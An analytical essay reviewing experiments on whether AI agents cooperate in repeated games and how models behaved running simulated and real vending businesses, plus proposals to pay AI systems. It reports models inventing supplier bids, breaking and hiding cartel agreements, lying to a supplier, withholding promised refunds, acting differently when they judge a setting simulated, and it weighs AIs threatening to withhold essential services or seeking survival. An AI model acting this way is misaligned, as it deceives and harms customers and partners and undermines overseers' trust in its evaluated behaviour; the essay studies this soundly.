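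Larger models differ a lot from one another. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts followed a format from earlier experiments by Akata and colleagues and stated that there would be ten rounds. Players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0.

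Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time in every round up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. The Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation in their written reasoning until round nine, then switched to terms about strategy and defection. A firm that was honest only to protect future business would behave in much the same way. If Gemini had reasoned all the way back from the last round, it would have defected from the start. GPT-5 Nano almost always did so, but a model that defected out of habit would behave the same way.

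Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10 to 20% for people. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training may have led its models to value cooperation for its own sake. Their cooperation had fallen from nearly 100% in the first round, but this may have had little to do with the approaching end. The larger models played against fixed strategies, some of which defected often. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after it had defected. If six opponents in ten cooperated in round nine, these rates alone would produce about 57% in round ten. (The larger models played each opponent only once per game, so all these percentages are rough.)

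A model that cooperates in the last round has some restraint that doesn't depend on future dealings, so it might also show restraint when trade ends. But an update can remove this restraint. Cooperation among OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8% to 57%. Customers who had learned to trust one version of an AI operator would therefore know little about how the next version would behave.

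*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) studied a game in which two players, like firms, choose how much to produce. Their joint profit is highest if each makes 3.75 units, but either can gain by making more. When the experimenters had the other player overproduce, the AI agent retaliated by raising its own output to 5, and it returned to 3.75 after the other player cut back. The agent raised its output as the game neared its end, to 4.5 units in round nine and 5.25 in the final round, the amount that maximised its own profit.

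### Games that could end at any time

Real operators rarely know when their last sale will be, so experiments with an uncertain end are closer to their situation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games. In each game, all the players do better if everyone cooperates, but a player can gain by defecting. On a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 100 (universal cooperation), the models scored 7 when they played once and 59 when they played with the same partner and an 80% chance of another round.

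Changing that chance to 70% or 90% made no difference. A selfish player would have cooperated at all three values, so this result doesn't show that the models ignored the future. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used for this test, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and betraying a cooperator gives 3. Betraying a partner who never forgives therefore gains 1 point now and loses 1 in every later round. That raises the player's expected total only if the expected number of later rounds is below one, which requires the chance of another round to be below 50%.

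In an earlier experiment, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments and told them the chance that each round would be the last. The points were the same as in Affonso's games and the break-even chance was again 50%, but these tournaments did include chances on both sides of it.

| Chance that a round is the last | Expected points from cooperating throughout | Expected points from defecting throughout | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
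|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

The expected points are calculated for a partner who cooperates until betrayed and then never cooperates again. Gemini's cooperation collapsed once defection would earn more points. GPT-4o mini became slightly more cooperative, and the tournament's selection rule eliminated it. Both are small, older models and each tournament ran only once, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance in a few games.

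Results like these depend on what the models were told. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. The first version compared this with the constant defection that theory predicts when every player knows which round is last. A corrected version acknowledged that the prompt had never told the models when the game would end, so cooperating could have been sensible.

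Reputation among strangers restrained models much less than repeated dealing with one partner. Players in *CoopEval* who changed partners every round scored only 32 when they could see one another's past moves, and 23 when they could also see how a partner's earlier partners had behaved with others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested games in which players decide whether to help someone who may never be able to repay them. Reasoning models mostly refused if the game had a fixed end. Without gossip, they refused even if it had no fixed end, since nobody else would hear how they had behaved. Klein and Leffler's theory likewise predicts that a firm will cheat if its cheating stays secret.

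Binding contracts worked best in *CoopEval*, where models that played only once but could first agree on payments for particular moves scored 80. This fits Salib's view that reputation needs the backing of law, at least among strangers.

Most of these experiments gave the models points to maximise, and the better models usually treated future dealings as a way to get more. They would presumably reason the same way about any other goal. The experiments can't show what a model would pursue if nobody had told it to maximise points.

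### Models that run a simulated business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in business roles, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model runs a vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and answering complaints. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version scores a model by its final balance, averaged over five runs. In a variant called Vending-Bench Arena, several models compete.

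Claude Opus 5, which Andon Labs tested in July 2026, made a lot of money and treated its partners badly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model set a record average balance of $11,182, but also invented rival suppliers' bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors in the Arena, compared with two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. It hid the breach of its agreement with Kimi K3 from that model for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi K3's prices.

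Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Claude Fable 5 had planned something similar a few weeks earlier. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This is the closest any of these tests came to service withdrawal. The plan was to keep the customer as a source of leverage as well as income, which resembles Hirschman's influence effect.

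In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 used a different threat to enforce a price cartel. It warned a competitor that it and an ally had much larger reserves, so the competitor would run out of money first in a price war. Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in recent Claude models, but Opus 4.8 also made less money, partly because it fell for fraudulent suppliers.

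The models also varied in how they treated customers. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to a refund and then didn't pay it because "every dollar matters". According to the website Claude World, the model later listed avoiding refunds, which had saved it hundreds of dollars, among its successes. Opus 4.7 paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested, while GPT-5.5 paid all of them and still made more money in the Arena.

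The simulation gave the Claude models little reason to care about repeat custom, so their behaviour in it is weak evidence that they were indifferent to it. Customers in the Arena nearly always chose the cheapest product, so a disappointed customer would probably come back if the price was low enough. The score also excluded sales after the year ended. Opus 4.8 kept notes with titles such as "endgame_plan", which suggests that it had that end point in mind. A human manager whose whole bonus depended on the year-end balance might also stop paying refunds near the end of the year.

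Opus 4.6 used a supplier's interest in future dealings to get a 40% discount. It told the supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. In fact, it had bought from others, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. A firm that needed the supplier next year would have had a reason to keep its promise of continued business.

Models may also behave worse because they can tell that the people they deal with are simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were part of the simulation. It called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later proposed it. In another set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that Fable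 5 avoided the misconduct that was easiest to detect, not the misconduct that did the most harm.

Awareness of the simulation could also make models behave better. Opus 4.8 considered what punishments the simulation might contain and sometimes declined to collude because it thought collusion would break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused on ethical grounds. The two refusals look the same in sales records, but concern about punishment would restrain a model only while punishment seemed likely.

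We therefore can't tell from these tests how the same models would run a real utility. TechFeed reports that Anthropic's own evaluation had found less deceptive behaviour in Opus 5 than in its other recent models. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replied that people can tell a video game from reality, but nobody has established that models can. Their conduct in the simulation is a direct warning if they can't and weaker evidence if they can, although an AI that mistook a real city for a simulation could still do a lot of damage.

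### Models that run real shops

The main failing of the models that ran the first real shops was generosity. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude was told in its prompt that it owned the shop, that its task was to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It lost money over time, and Anthropic staff goaded it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

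Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model for a second phase, but similar experiments still showed the weakness. In a separate trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters manipulated a vending bot into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a later Andon Labs shop that had no customers and was losing money fast in September. But PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported strong early trade at a café in Stockholm, where Andon Labs signed the lease and gave an AI agent called Mona a budget and full authority over operations.

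A model that gives away its stock is not acting as though it needs revenue, though it is clearly not about to extort anyone by withholding services either. Its training to be helpful seems to have outweighed the instruction to make a profit, even though the prompt called it the owner. If a later model were less helpful, the need for income might not restrain it instead, because that need was never strong.

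The shops also depended on people to restock them, which a model might not account for. Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in offices by August 2025. AI agents made all the business decisions, and the company's staff could restock the machines for a fee, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). An agent that stopped serving customers would have lost that help as well as its sales. The published results from these shops don't show whether an agent would consider this loss before refusing service, because nobody gave the agents anything to gain by refusing.

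### Payments and promises to AI systems

If a model receives nothing from its work, its developer could give it something to lose. Some safety researchers propose offering AI systems something in return for cooperation, such as computing time, money to spend on harmless projects, or a promise not to run copies of the model on certain kinds of input. Their main aim is to get a misaligned AI to reveal its goals or stop holding back its abilities, but a developer could make the same kind of offer to an AI for keeping a service running.

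A single payment would restrain an AI only until the AI received it. A continuing income would restrain it for longer, because the AI would lose the remaining payments if it stopped the service. But a model that is paid monthly and expects its developer to replace it in six months has only six payments to lose. To extend the restraint, the developer would have to keep paying after the model stopped running, towards something the model cares about.

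One suggestion is to always store models rather than delete them, and to run them from time to time. This might satisfy an AI that wanted to survive for its own sake. It would do much less for an AI that wanted to survive to finish a task, since the AI couldn't work on the task while in storage.

The AI would also have to believe the promise. Its developer controls most of what it sees, and can wipe its memory and make the same offer again. Suppose a developer promises computing time worth $100 million to an AI that keeps a payment network running through a dispute. If the AI thinks there is an even chance that people would keep the promise, then halves that estimate because the evidence for the offer might be fake, the promise is worth $25 million to it. A threat with a 30% chance of winning a concession worth $100 million would be more attractive, unless the AI stood to lose something else.

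Companies could make their promises to AIs more believable by setting up a foundation to hold the money, adopting a public policy on when they may lie to AIs, and first building a record of keeping small promises. Small favours are the easiest to make credible, because doing them may take less effort than faking the evidence. An offer large enough to outweigh an AI's control of an essential service would be much harder to make credible.

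Payment could also reward AIs for being willing to cause harm. If a company paid each AI just enough that it wouldn't regret cooperating, an AI willing to black out a city would receive more than one that had scruples about it. An AI that expected this rule might want to appear dangerous, or even be dangerous. The company could avoid some of this problem by fixing payments for reliable service in advance and giving them to scrupulous and unscrupulous systems alike.

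There is little evidence that models respond to a real stake. When a researcher asked Claude 3 Opus, an older model, what it might do with a payment, it named a few things it could imagine wanting, but added that it wasn't fully convinced these were true preferences rather than just extrapolations from its training. The models in *CoopEval* responded strongly to contracts that moved points between players, but they had been told to want points.

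A better test would offer a model a reward outside the game, vary its size, and deliver it as promised. The model's choices should stay roughly the same whether the wording hints that the experimenter hopes for a yes or a no. If a larger reward made the model more willing to keep a service running despite a tempting concession, the reward would be restraining it somewhat as revenue restrains a power company. If the model kept the service running whatever the offer, its restraint would come from its values, its training or a suspicion that someone was watching, and would have little to do with losing customers.
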